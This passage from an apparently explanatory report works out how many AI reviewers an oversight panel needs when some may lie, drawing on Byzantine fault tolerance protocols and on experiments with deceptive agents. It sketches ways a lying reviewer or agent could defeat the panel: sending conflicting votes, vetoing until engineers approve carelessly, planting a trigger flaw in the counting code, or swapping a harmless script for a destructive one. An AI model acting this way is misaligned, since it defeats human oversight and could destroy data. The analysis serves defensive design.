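With four members and one liar, q is three. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. With three members, q can be no more than two, and two pairs may have only the liar in common. Stutsman shows this happening to Paxos, a standard protocol for machines that crash but do not lie. If members can only crash, the groups need to share only one member, so 2f+1 members are enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* uses this number.

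A quorum of 2f+1 is the right size only when n is exactly 3f+1. On a panel of six with one possible liar, 2f+1 is three, so three reviewers could certify "safe" while the other three certify "unsafe". The rule 2q−n > f requires a quorum of at least four for this panel.

A panel can be smaller if it is allowed to stall. If three reviewers must all sign before a change runs, two conflicting verdicts can't both get the signatures they need, but any one reviewer can hold up every case by not signing. That may be acceptable when a stalled decision only leaves a script unrun. A deadline, such as blocking the change if the signatures are incomplete by noon, brings back the risk of conflicting decisions when reviewers act separately. D could send its signature to A at 11:59 and never to B, so that A runs the change on its server while B blocks it.

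Designers could instead set a generous time limit and treat anyone who misses it as faulty. Dwork and colleagues object that if the limit is too short, every member may soon count as faulty. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* adds that an attacker can delay honest members until the others exclude them, which is generally easier than taking control of them. AI reviewers are especially hard to time because a long script, a long chain of reasoning or a busy server can each delay an honest verdict. Some time limit must still eventually hold, because if message delays are unlimited, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision after even one crash.

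### How PBFT uses the overlap

PBFT, the protocol whose voting Artzt and deVadoss adopted, combines 3f+1 members with quorums of 2f+1. It keeps copies of a service in step by making them carry out the same requests in the same order. One member, the *primary*, proposes the order. With A as primary and one possible liar among four members, a request goes through these steps:

1. A client sends A a signed request. A gives it the next number, say 7, and sends the proposal to B, C and D. This is the pre-prepare phase.
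2. B, C and D each check that they have accepted no other proposal for number 7, then send everyone a signed "prepare" message.
3. A member that holds the proposal and two matching prepare messages knows that three of the four members support this request as number 7. It sends everyone a "commit" message.
4. A member that holds three matching commit messages, its own included, carries out the request once it has finished all earlier ones, and replies to the client.
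5. The client accepts a result when two members report it, since one of them must be honest.

If A is lying, it might propose one request to B and a different one to C and D. B needs a matching prepare message from C or D, but both are honest and will not send one. C and D can send each other matching messages, so their request may go through. Both requests could succeed only if an honest member had signed for both.

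The commit phase protects decisions when the panel replaces its primary. After the prepare phase, C has proof that a quorum supports the request but can't tell whether any other member has it. If C acted immediately and A then failed, the others might give number 7 to a different request. Once C holds three commit messages, at least two honest members have the proof. The new primary must receive messages from three members before it starts, and at least one of those three has the proof.

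Liskov explains that the new primary cannot go by what most members report, because as many as 2f of them may name the wrong request. Of these, f are lying and f are honest members that the old primary misled. Members therefore present certificates, each a set of matching signed messages from 2f+1 members. The signatures let one honest member with a certificate override a majority that names the wrong request, but they do not reduce the size of the panel here.

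Members replace the primary when a timer runs out, and they wait twice as long after each failed attempt. The role passes to each member in turn, so at most f faulty primaries can serve in a row. Late messages can delay a decision, but they cannot make honest members carry out different requests under the same sequence number.

The overlap also protects decisions that later change. MIT's *6.5840 2024 Lecture 22* (2024), the notes for a course on distributed systems, gives the example of a stored grade that someone later changes. A panel's withdrawal of an approval could go wrong in the same way. Suppose three members store the approval and two matching replies are enough. A and the liar D confirm the withdrawal, but B misses the message. When the deployment server later checks whether the script may run, B and D both reply "approved", and it runs. With a fourth member and a requirement of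 three matching replies, the server would get two replies each way, which would show that something was wrong.

PBFT also requires its members to be deterministic, which language models judging a script may not be. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes a workaround for values such as clock readings. The primary collects signed proposals from 2f+1 members, then the panel agrees on that set of proposals and applies a fixed rule to it, such as taking the median. A panel could handle verdicts the same way.

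But the primary chooses which proposals go into the bundle. Suppose A, B and C are honest, and the primary D is lying. A and B vote "unsafe", and C votes "safe". D can vote "safe" and bundle its vote with those of A and C, leaving out B's. The bundle then has two votes to one for "safe", even though most of the honest reviewers voted "unsafe". If A, B and C had all voted "unsafe", D could not have done this, because any three votes would include at least two of theirs.

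### A shared record

If all members read the votes from one trustworthy log, D cannot show A one vote and B another. If honest votes also reach the log by a known deadline, 2f+1 members are enough, because they can take the majority of the votes they read.

Log entries must never change once they are written. Lamport and colleagues note that two processors can get different values even from a working clock if they read it while it is advancing. A shared file that the reviewers can edit has the same weakness, because D could write "safe", wait until A has read it, and then replace it with "unsafe".

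If one server keeps the log, every member must trust it, much as they would trust an outside counter. A group of servers could instead keep the log by running PBFT, and the 3f+1 bound would then apply to those servers. They only store and order messages, so they can be ordinary machines without a language model. To tolerate one faulty server and one lying reviewer, the panel would need four inexpensive log servers and three AI reviewers.

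Without a known deadline, 2f+1 members are not always enough, even with a shared log. Dwork and colleagues prove the 3f+1 bound without relying on equivocation. Their proof covers signed messages that arrive on time between members that may be slow, and the same reasoning applies to a log. Suppose that on a panel of three, A has posted "unsafe", B has posted "safe", and C has posted nothing. Since C may have crashed, the panel must eventually decide with one vote each way. If its rule gives "safe", C may turn out to be an honest but slow reviewer that also judged the change "unsafe", in which case B lied and overruled both honest reviewers. If the rule gives "unsafe", a liar can block a change that both honest reviewers approved.

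If a panel cannot wait for more than n−f votes, it must allow for f of those votes being false. The remaining n−2f honest votes have to outnumber the false ones, which again requires n > 3f. A panel that cares mainly about preventing false approvals does not need to meet this bound. For example, a panel of three reviewers could require two "safe" votes in the log before a change runs. One lying reviewer could not then get a change approved alone, although it could sometimes hold up a good one.

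### Trusted hardware inside each member

Chun, Maniatis and colleagues propose in *Attested Append-Only Memory* to give each member a small trusted log instead of one log that all members share. The rest of the member's machine may be faulty or controlled by an attacker. The later designs TrInc and MinBFT reduce the trusted part to little more than a device that numbers messages.

Suppose D wants to send "safe" to A and "unsafe" to B. It must first enter each message in its trusted log, which assigns the next free number and signs the number and message together. If "safe" is number 7, the log will never sign another message as number 7. D could enter "unsafe" as number 8 and send it to B, but B processes D's messages in order and will not act on number 8 until it has seen number 7. D can still stop sending messages, but it cannot get A and B to accept different histories.

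As a result, two quorums no longer need to share an honest member, because even a liar cannot support conflicting requests under the same number. An overlap of one member is enough, so 2q−n ≥ 1. Together with q ≤ n−f, this gives n ≥ 2f+1, the same bound as for crashes. These designs need three members instead of four to tolerate one liar in a partially synchronous system. The saving applies to agreeing on the order of requests. It does not help a panel that must always reach a verdict reflecting the honest votes while some members may be slow, because a liar can defeat that panel without equivocating.

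For AI replicas, ordinary software may already do much of what this hardware does. If a program takes one verdict from each model and sends identical copies to all the others, a model cannot equivocate unless it gains control of the program. Replicas can equivocate again if they question one another in separate conversations or have tools for sending messages themselves. Recording the whole discussion in a log that every replica reads would prevent this.

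The table gives the smallest panel for each combination of assumptions. "Known limit" means a synchronous system and "unknown limit" a partially synchronous one.

| Messages | Delays | What the panel must achieve | Minimum n | f=1 | f=2 | f=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | Known limit | Agree on what one member said | 3f+1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Signed | Known limit | Agree on what one member said | f+2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
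| Signed | Known limit | Reach a verdict that reflects the honest votes | 2f+1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Signed | Unknown limit | Agree on requests or on a verdict | 3f+1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Trustworthy shared log | Known limit | Reach a verdict that reflects the honest votes | 2f+1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Trusted log in each member | Unknown limit | Agree on the order of requests | 2f+1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Either kind of log | Unknown limit | Always reach a verdict that reflects the honest votes | 3f+1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

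## How many replicas are needed if a trusted party counts the votes?

So far the reviewers have had to establish the result among themselves. Lamport and colleagues briefly mention that when several processors compute the same result, the voting can instead be done "externally by the users of the output". In the running example, A, B and C would each send a verdict to the deployment server, which acts as the trusted counter and alone decides whether the script runs. C then gains nothing by telling A and B different things.

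Most panels of language models already rely on a trusted party to count the votes. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier methods for combining the answers of several models and finds that they normally assume a trusted coordinator or well-behaved participants. With a trusted coordinator, the number of replicas needed can be found by simple arithmetic if honest replicas always judge correctly. That is a strong assumption, but it lets us consider the harm from lying replicas separately from the harm from honest mistakes.

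### Approving and blocking

Let q be the number of "safe" votes the server must receive before it runs a change.

- If the change is bad, every honest reviewer votes "unsafe", and at most f liars vote "safe". The liars cannot get it approved as long as q is greater than f.
- If the change is good, at least n−f honest reviewers vote "safe". The liars cannot block it as long as q is at most n−f.

To prevent both errors, q must be at least f+1 and at most n−f. This is possible only if n is at least 2f+1. If n is exactly 2f+1, q must be f+1, a simple majority.

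The server doesn't need a deadline. It doesn't run the change until q "safe" votes arrive, and the honest reviewers eventually cast them if the change is good. The shared log without a deadline needed 3f+1 members only because honest reviewers might disagree, which they never do if they always judge correctly.

The two errors need not have the same safety margin. It takes *q* liars to approve a bad change and *n*−*q*+1 to block a good one, so raising *q* by one means a wrong approval takes one more liar and a wrong block takes one fewer. To withstand *a* liars who want a bad change approved and *b* liars who want a good one blocked, a panel needs *a*+*b*+1 members.

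*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) describes an architecture that uses four modules and requires three matching votes. If a trusted party counted the votes, two faulty modules together could not get a bad action approved, and one faulty module could not block a good one. The fourth module therefore adds protection against wrong approvals, but a designer who expects at most one faulty module can do without it.

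*TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralized AI services, has a similar margin. Auditors vote on each part of the work under review, and a part passes if the "pass" votes carry at least 66% of the total weight. With ten auditors of equal weight, a part needs seven votes to pass. *TRUST* describes this rule as tolerating three faulty auditors out of ten, and three is the largest number that cannot block good work. If honest auditors never err, even six liars could not pass bad work.

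The one-half limit also applies to panels that give scores, if the counter combines them properly. Suppose A and B honestly rate a script's danger at 80 and 85 out of 100, C dishonestly rates it at 0, and the server runs anything below 60. The script runs if the counter uses the average, which is 55, but not if it uses the median, which is 80. With 2f+1 scores, f liars cannot push the median outside the range of the honest scores. *RoPoLL* proves that if the counter accepts out-of-range values, one bad judge can shift the average without limit, even on a large panel. It recommends the geometric median, a version of the median for judges who score several qualities at once, which limits the effect of corrupt judges as long as they make up less than half the panel.

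### When one objection is enough

If q equals n, every reviewer has a veto. A panel of f+1 then always includes an honest reviewer who will object to a bad change, so two reviewers are enough if at most one may lie. But a single liar can also block every change, and MIT's course notes reject a design for a replicated service for this reason.

The server has to count a missing vote as an objection. If it ran every change that nobody had opposed by noon, an attacker could get a harmful change through just by delaying the honest reviewer's objection until after noon.

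The table compares the veto with a simple majority and the threshold that deVadoss and Artzt use. Each entry under f gives the votes required and the panel size.

| Rule | f=1 | f=2 | f=3 | Liars needed to approve a bad change | Liars needed to block a good change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, n=f+1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | f+1 | 1 |
| Majority, n=2f+1 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 7 | f+1 | f+1 |
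| 2f+1 votes, n=3f+1 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 10 | 2f+1 | f+1 |

The best rule depends on how much harm each error would do. If the server wrongly approves the clean-up script, the company may lose backups that it cannot recover. If it wrongly blocks the script, old files stay on the disk until an engineer looks into it, or until the disk fills up and the database stops. For this script, two reviewers with vetoes may be better than three who vote by majority. For a change that closes a security hole, a wrong block could be the more harmful error, since the hole stays open.

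Frequent blocking can also lead to wrong approvals, because someone has to review the blocked changes. He and Yu warn that operators who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly. A lying replica that vetoes everything could tire the engineers until one of them approves a destructive script.

In He and Yu's prototype, only validators in roles critical to a particular change, such as a security or backup reviewer, can veto it, and only when the system rates their confidence highly enough. With vetoes, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes instead of 3.7%, and it rejected only slightly more safe changes (3.1% instead of 2.6%). But the test measured validators' ordinary mistakes on synthetic scenarios, so it doesn't show how many good changes a lying validator with a veto would block.

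A veto does much less harm if the counter can check the objection. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to customers who pay several untrusted companies to train or run a model. If two companies return different results, they compare fingerprints of their intermediate steps until they find the first operation on which they differ. A referee then repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model, and rejects the company that got it wrong. The customer gets the correct result if just one company is honest, so f+1 companies are enough.

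The method requires honest companies to produce identical results down to the last bit. Different chips may add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently, so Arun and colleagues built a library that fixes the order. A referee could not settle whether a script is safe by repeating a single operation.

Some objections, however, rest on facts that the server can look up. If a reviewer objects that the script would delete the last restore point, for example, the server could check the backup catalogue. In He and Yu's prototype, each proposed change comes with conditions of this kind, such as a requirement that at least one restore volume exist. If honest reviewers could back every objection with a checkable fact, f+1 reviewers would prevent both errors, because the server could dismiss a liar's baseless veto. But the server can't tell an honest objector from a liar when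 an objection rests on judgement alone.

### Four votes to one

An example from deVadoss and Artzt shows that the voting rule can matter as much as the number of replicas. A self-driving car has five decision modules. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag and vote to continue, while the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car follows the majority and drives on. DeVadoss and Artzt present this as a success because the fifth module is mistaken in their example.

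The votes would look the same if the object were a person and the other four modules had missed it. With the same five modules, the car's behaviour depends on how many votes it needs to continue:

| Votes needed to continue | What the car does | Faulty modules needed to make it drive on wrongly | Faulty modules needed to make it brake wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Continues | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | Continues | 4 | 2 |
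| 5 of 5 | Brakes | 5 | 1 |

If at most one module is faulty and the others never err, the four modules must be right, and braking would be pointless. A designer who requires all five votes is guarding against four modules being wrong together. But any one module can then stop the car, and sudden braking in traffic can also injure people.

DeVadoss and Artzt discuss this trade-off. They note that if three of five modules must flag a hazard, the system may miss one that only a single specialized module can detect, and they suggest requiring unanimity for extremely sensitive actions. They also describe consensus protocols as cautious because nothing happens until a quorum agrees. That is true of a script waiting to run on a server, but a moving car keeps moving when the modules haven't reached a quorum. If two modules fail to report and the other three split two to one, neither braking nor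 continuing gets three votes, so the outcome depends on which one the designer made the default.

### Keeping the larger number away from the models

Distributed computing has long used 2f+1 replicas for producing answers. Schneider (1990) explains in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* that a replicated service needs this many to withstand f Byzantine faults if it takes the majority's output as its answer. If replicas fail only by stopping, and others can detect this, f+1 are enough because every output that appears is correct.

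Schneider's figure holds only if all working replicas process the same requests in the same order. To distribute the requests, he relies on a protocol that satisfies IC1 and IC2, so the service still has to solve the Byzantine generals problem before its replicas start to compute.

AI reviewers may need to see requests in the same order if they remember earlier ones, but not if they judge each request afresh. Suppose the company has two restore points, X and Y, and must keep at least one. Two requests arrive, one to delete X and one to delete Y. A sees the request for X first, votes "safe", and then votes "unsafe" on Y because X will be gone. B sees them in the opposite order, so it votes "safe" on Y and "unsafe" on X. C is lying and votes "safe" on both. Each request gets two "safe" votes out of three, so the server deletes both restore points, even though A and B each judged correctly from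 what they had seen.

A trusted server can prevent this by submitting one request at a time. He and Yu's prototype has a similar safeguard. Every vote carries a number that identifies the state of the system, and the number increases after each change. Once the server has deleted X, it ignores the votes on Y because their number is out of date.

Where no single server can be trusted to set the order, a group of machines can do it. Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003), in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, divide the work between two groups:

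1. A client sends its request to 3f+1 ordering machines, of which up to f may be faulty.
2. These machines agree on a number for the request, and at least 2f+1 of them certify it.
3. A separate group of 2g+1 replicas, of which up to g may be faulty, checks the certificate, carries out the requests in numerical order and certifies the results.
4. The client accepts a result that g+1 replicas have certified.

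Earlier systems had the same 3f+1 machines order requests and compute the answers. Yin and colleagues separated the two jobs because the replicas that compute answers usually cost much more. They need more processing power and storage, and somebody has to write several different versions of the service if the replicas are to fail independently. The ordering software is generic, so many services can share it. With an extra layer of machines to stop faulty replicas from leaking secrets, the prototype took only 16% longer on a file-system benchmark than an earlier combined design.

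The case for this separation is stronger when the replicas are language models. In He and Yu's tests, a panel of two validators used about 8,100 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per change, and a panel of seven used about 82,700. An ordering machine, like the log servers described earlier, needs no language model. The designer can also set f and g separately, according to how far each group can be trusted. If up to one ordering machine and up to four models may be faulty, the system needs four ordinary machines and nine models. A single group that did both jobs and tolerated four faulty models would need thirteen models.

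Yin and colleagues' design, like PBFT, requires honest replicas to return identical results, so its ordering machines attach a timestamp and random bits to each request for all replicas to use. Two different language models would still write different reviews, so the counter should compare only their verdicts. Honest reviewers' verdicts will match, assuming they always judge correctly.

### Who can be the counter

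Schneider points out that a system with a single vote counter cannot tolerate that counter's failure. If the output goes to a client, his solution is to let the client count. A faulty client could misread the result even if another party had counted the votes correctly, so letting it count adds no new point of failure. Yin and colleagues call this "fate sharing".

By this reasoning, the best vote counter for an oversight quorum is the system that carries out the action. An attacker who controls the deployment server can already run the script without asking the reviewers, so letting that server count the votes gives the attacker no additional power. A separate vote-counting service would be a new target, because an attacker who controlled it could get the script past a deployment server that was working properly.

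The counter must not fail along with a replica. Schneider warns that when two components run on the same processor, one failure can disable both. If D can edit files on the deployment server, D is effectively both a reviewer and the counter. The design by He and Yu therefore runs each validator in an isolated environment without network access or permission to change anything, and destroys it after the vote.

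Their prototype also keeps the trusted part small. One program chooses the validators and collects their signed votes, and a separate gate controls execution. The gate independently determines which validators should have been on the panel, checks their signatures and applies the voting rule again. An attacker who takes over the collecting program can withhold votes but can't replace the panel with validators of their own choosing. The guarantee still depends on the gate, its keys and its list of validators, which He and Yu assume to be secure.

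A person can also count the votes. An engineer can easily tell whether two of three reviewers approved a change, but normally has to rely on a screen that another program fills in. If that program is faulty, the engineer can get the wrong result without miscounting.

### What brings 3f+1 back

The strongest reason to replace a single counter is that its failure makes the whole panel fail. For physical equipment, Schneider proposes replicating both the counter and the device it controls. In his example, an aircraft wing flap has 2f+1 actuators, each driven by its own voter, and is built to move in the direction most of the actuators push. Its movement is the result of the vote, so no further counter is needed.

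These counters don't need to agree with one another as long as honest reviewers always vote alike. With 2f+1 reviewers and a majority rule, every working counter reaches the right verdict even if the f liars send different votes to different counters. But if honest reviewers split, with A voting "safe" and B voting "unsafe", C can tell one counter "safe" and another "unsafe", and two working counters will reach opposite results. The counters then have to agree on what C said. This takes 3f+1 counters if the votes are unsigned or delays have no known limit, and 2f+1 if the votes are signed and arrive by a known deadline. The counters can be ordinary machines, and the panel needs no additional models.

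Counters that receive the same votes may not need to process them in the same order. In Schneider's election example, nobody can vote twice and the winner needs more than half of all possible votes, so every counter reaches the same result whatever order the votes arrive in. If the threshold were lower, say two votes out of four, and the reviewers split evenly, the result would depend on which verdict got its second vote first.

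Full agreement is also useful when several people rely on the result. Suppose a faulty counter tells the operations team that the panel approved a change and tells the security team that the panel blocked it. Operations runs the change, but security doesn't watch for damage because it believes the change was blocked. The counter is in the same position as the lying commander, and the two teams are its lieutenants. If any one of these three parties might be faulty and their messages are unsigned, the teams need a fourth party to reliably agree on a result. The 3f+1 bound here applies to the counter and the teams, however many models are on the panel.

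The counter can avoid this problem by passing on the reviewers' signed votes along with the total. If there are five reviewers and at most two lie, each team should require three signatures before accepting either verdict. When the three honest reviewers all vote "safe", the counter can collect at most two signatures for "unsafe". It can still withhold votes from one team, but it can't give the two teams proof of opposite verdicts.

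Replicas may also receive different evidence, just as a faulty radar can give different readings to different computers. In an oversight quorum, the evidence may come from the agent that the panel is supposed to check. The agent could send A and B a harmless script, collect two "safe" votes, and then give the server a destructive one. The script's fingerprint in each signed vote prevents this if the server counts only votes whose fingerprint matches the script it is about to run. In He and Yu's prototype, a trusted control system also collects the relevant system data and gives it to the validators as read-only files, and the votes include a fingerprint of the evidence.

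If the server may reject a request when the fingerprints differ, the panel needs no extra members, and an agent that sends out conflicting versions of the evidence only blocks its own request. The 3f+1 bound applies again if nobody trusted distributes the evidence, the messages are unsigned, and the panel must still reach a verdict. The source of the evidence is then the commander, and everyone who receives it directly is a lieutenant. If the reviewers exchange the evidence among themselves, the bound applies to the models. The designer can avoid this by having a separate group of ordinary machines do the exchange, as Yin and colleagues do with requests. Neither arrangement helps if all the reviewers receive the same false evidence.

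Finally, an AI system may have written the counter's code. The voting rule is easy to check. Each reviewer's vote can be "safe", "unsafe" or missing, so a panel of four has 81 possible combinations and a panel of thirteen has about 1.6 million, and a computer can test them all. The code that parses the reviewers' replies is harder to check because it has to handle any text. In the experiments in *RoPoLL*, malformed replies received a score of zero on every quality, and as many as 33% of the smallest judge's replies on a set of multilingual prompts were malformed. On a scale that measures danger, the same fallback would record an unreadable reply as a rating of harmless. A model could deliberately hide a similar flaw in the code to get bad changes approved, perhaps one triggered by a particular comment in the script.

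Running 3f+1 copies of this code would not help, because every copy would contain the flaw. Three independently written counters could tolerate a flaw in one of them if the database accepted only changes signed by two. Yin and colleagues raise the obvious objection to adding more voters: "Who votes on the voters?" Some component still has to check the two signatures, but that program is much smaller, and so easier to get right, than one that interprets the replies of language models.

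## What happens when language models try to reach agreement with liars among them?

The protocols and counters described so far are ordinary programs, which follow their rules exactly. A language model on a panel might just supply a verdict, which a program sends to the other members and counts. Or the models might run the agreement themselves, with each one reading the others' messages and deciding whom to believe, when to change its answer and when to stop.

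In most experiments that place liars among language models, the models run the agreement themselves. The theorem behind the 3f+1 bound assumes that honest members follow an exact protocol. Models that are only prompted to reach consensus have no such protocol, so a panel of them may fail even with 3f+1 members.

### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of models a simple task. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent proposes a number with a short public explanation, reads the other proposals and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group reaches *valid consensus* if it stops in time, all honest agents hold the same number, and at least one honest agent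 started with that number.

Without liars, a program could solve this in one round by having everyone adopt the lowest number, but the models reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%; both are small open models from one family. The overall success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning in the prompt that liars might be present cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

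Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number of liars. Even one liar sharply reduced the success rate. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number. The liars could not send different messages to different agents, so the honest agents would still have agreed if they had all adopted the lowest number, although that number might have come from a liar.

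The stopping rule helps to explain the timeouts. The liars' instructions described voting to continue as usually the best choice. If every liar does so, the honest agents must supply all the votes to stop:

| Liars | Agents in total | Agents required by 3f+1 | Votes needed to stop | Honest votes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
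| 4 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 8 |

With three or four liars, one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going until it times out, which counts as a failure even if all eight honest agents hold the same number. The voting prompt also asked them whether the honest agents had reached consensus, which they could not know for sure without knowing who was honest.

Only the group of twelve has fewer members than the 3f+1 bound requires, so the failures with one to three liars happened in groups where a suitable program could have ensured agreement. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one set of instructions for the liars, so the results do not show which strategy would do the most damage.

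### Dropping the highest and lowest values

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used a similar game without the stopping vote. Fifteen honest agents, all running the small model Llama-3.2-3B, exchange numbers for a fixed number of rounds and succeed if they all end with the same number. With that many honest agents, the group satisfies the 3f+1 bound for up to seven liars.

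The models often failed well within that limit. In one set of ten runs per setting, they agreed seven times without liars, once with two liars and three times with four. With six liars, the group failed in all ten runs whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Anand and Pappas then placed a simple program between the agents. Before an honest model sees the latest proposals, the program sorts them and removes the f lowest and the f highest. This *trimming filter* comes from a 1986 algorithm for approximate agreement.

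Suppose reviewers A, B and C rate a script's danger at 20, 30 and 40, and the liar D sends everyone a rating of 100. With f set to one, the filter removes the lowest and highest ratings, A's honest 20 and D's 100, and leaves 30 and 40. If D had sent 35 instead, the filter would have left 30 and 35. D's 35 could not pull the group outside the range of the honest ratings, because it lies between two of them.

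The original algorithm has to work even if D equivocates. Suppose D sends 0 to A and C but 100 to B, and each reviewer moves to the midpoint of the ratings that remain:

| Reviewer | Ratings received, including its own | After the filter | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 30, 40 | 20, 30 | 25 |
| B | 20, 30, 40, 100 | 30, 40 | 35 |
| C | 0, 20, 30, 40 | 20, 30 | 25 |

The gap between the honest ratings has shrunk from 20 points to 10. If D repeats the trick in the next round, the gap will shrink to 5.

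With only three reviewers, the same lie can stop A and B from ever agreeing. A holds 20 and B holds 40, and D sends 0 to A and 100 to B. A's list is 0, 20, 40, so the filter leaves A with its own rating of 20. B's list is 20, 40, 100, so the filter leaves B with its own 40.

In the experiment, Anand and Pappas used the filter but let the language models choose their next numbers. The models agreed in nearly 100% of runs, even with eight or more liars, which is more than the 3f+1 bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that the bound concerns the worst possible adversary, whereas their liars pushed towards the ends of the scale, some high and some low. With eight liars there are 23 agents, and the filter removes sixteen numbers. If all eight liars are at the extremes, the seven remaining numbers all come from honest agents.

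The liars did not know about the filter and sent the same number to everyone, so they could not use the strategy that keeps A and B apart. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer liar could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the range of the honest participants' numbers.

The filter also helped when no liars were present. With f set to six, the models agreed in all ten runs, compared with six out of ten without the filter. Some of the improvement therefore came from giving honest models a narrower set of numbers to choose from. Setting f too high did no harm in these tests, which is useful because a designer may know only an upper limit on the number of liars.

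### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, report a method called CP-WBFT that works when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. This would be far beyond the one-third limit, but the six "Byzantine" agents are weaker models that try to answer correctly. In one version, the reliable agent is GPT-4o-mini and the other six are GPT-3.5-turbo. In this report's terms, all seven are honest replicas, and some of them make mistakes.

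CP-WBFT gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if it scores higher than the agent's own. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average score. In one example, six agents answer 18 to an arithmetic problem, each with a score of 0.005, and the seventh answers 6 with a score of 0.656. The other agents switch to 6, which is correct.

One version asks each model how confident it is. The other uses a *probe*, a small statistical model that reads the language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Zheng and colleagues trained the probes on answers already marked right or wrong, so the scores carry information about the truth that does not come from the other agents' messages. One correct answer among seven is enough if the scores can reliably identify it.

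This doesn't contradict the theorem, because there faulty members may lie about everything, including their confidence, and honest members have only messages to go by. Zheng and colleagues also tested only ten questions per task, which they chose because the stronger model tended to answer them correctly and the weaker one did not.

With the probe and every agent connected to every other, all seven agents ended with the right answer to all ten maths and all ten safety questions. The version that relies on stated confidence was less impressive. On the maths questions, 70% of the agents' initial answers were correct, so on average about five of the seven were right before they exchanged anything. On the safety questions, the group chose correctly only 30% of the time.

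Stated confidence is also easy to fake. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested CP-WBFT with adversaries that gave a weaker model's answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. In a group of four GPT-5 agents, two GPT-4o agents and one such adversary, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 85% to 17%.

Lee and colleagues propose that each agent should score the answers it receives instead of trusting the sender's score. The agent discards the lowest-rated answers, up to a set number and only if they score below its own, then reconsiders its answer in light of the rest. They compared this method with CP-WBFT on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, using four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries. All four honest agents initially solved every problem. After six rounds of discussion, their accuracy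 was 10% with CP-WBFT and 93% when they scored the answers themselves.

With three liars, the 3f+1 bound requires ten agents, and this group had only seven. But the honest agents could check the mathematics themselves, and the liars did not adapt their strategy. The four honest agents began with the right answer every time, and the discussion gave the liars a chance to change honest votes. A trusted counter taking a simple majority of the first answers would have been correct on every problem, which is better than either method did.

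The probe version of CP-WBFT is harder to fool with a false confidence report, but someone trustworthy must run the models and read their activations. The operator of an oversight panel could do this with open models. Zheng and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary right and wrong answers, so it is untested whether a probe would give a low score to a model that knows the right answer and deliberately gives a wrong one.

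### When a model weighs the arguments

Some systems let one model read all the contributions and write the final answer. In the running example, the deployment server would pass the reviewers' written arguments to another language model and ask it whether to run the script. That model replaces the trusted counter, but unlike a program that counts votes, it can be persuaded.

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested an arrangement of seven models. Three models answered a question, three more read those answers and wrote improved ones, and a seventh, the aggregator, read the improved answers and produced the result. Wolf and colleagues instructed one model in the middle group to argue for a wrong conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence.

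One liar in a group of seven models cut the group's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a reference model, from 49.2% to 37.9%. The aggregator scored 38.1% on its own, so the liar removed the benefit of using seven models.

The damage was greater in a reading test where the six other models each saw only part of a passage and the aggregator saw none of it. One deceptive model lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Removing the deceptive model's contribution raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, even though the group also lost that model's part of the passage. When all six models had the full passage and the aggregator was Llama-3.1-70B, one deceptive model lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%.

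In one defence, a program sorted the three improved answers into two groups by similarity of meaning and discarded the smaller group before the aggregator read the rest. This raised accuracy in the first reading test from 44% to 82% and restored the full win rate on AlpacaEval. Wolf and colleagues tested the defences against a single liar. If two of the three models in the middle group told the same lie, the program would probably discard the honest answer.

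One liar among seven is well within the 3f+1 limit, but the limit gives no protection here because it does not apply to the protocol the system runs. The aggregator has no rule to stop one convincing but dishonest argument from outweighing two honest ones.

### Stronger models without liars

The models in the number games were small, and newer ones are much better at coordinating. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network and asked them to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. Each agent saw only its neighbours' choices. Half the agents earned slightly more if the group chose red, and the other half if it chose blue, but none earned anything unless all 36 agreed.

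Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached consensus in 129 of 180 games. Six older open models, tested under the same conditions, did so in 2 of 1,080. Letting the older models send messages to the whole network helped two of them considerably, but three of the six still never reached consensus.

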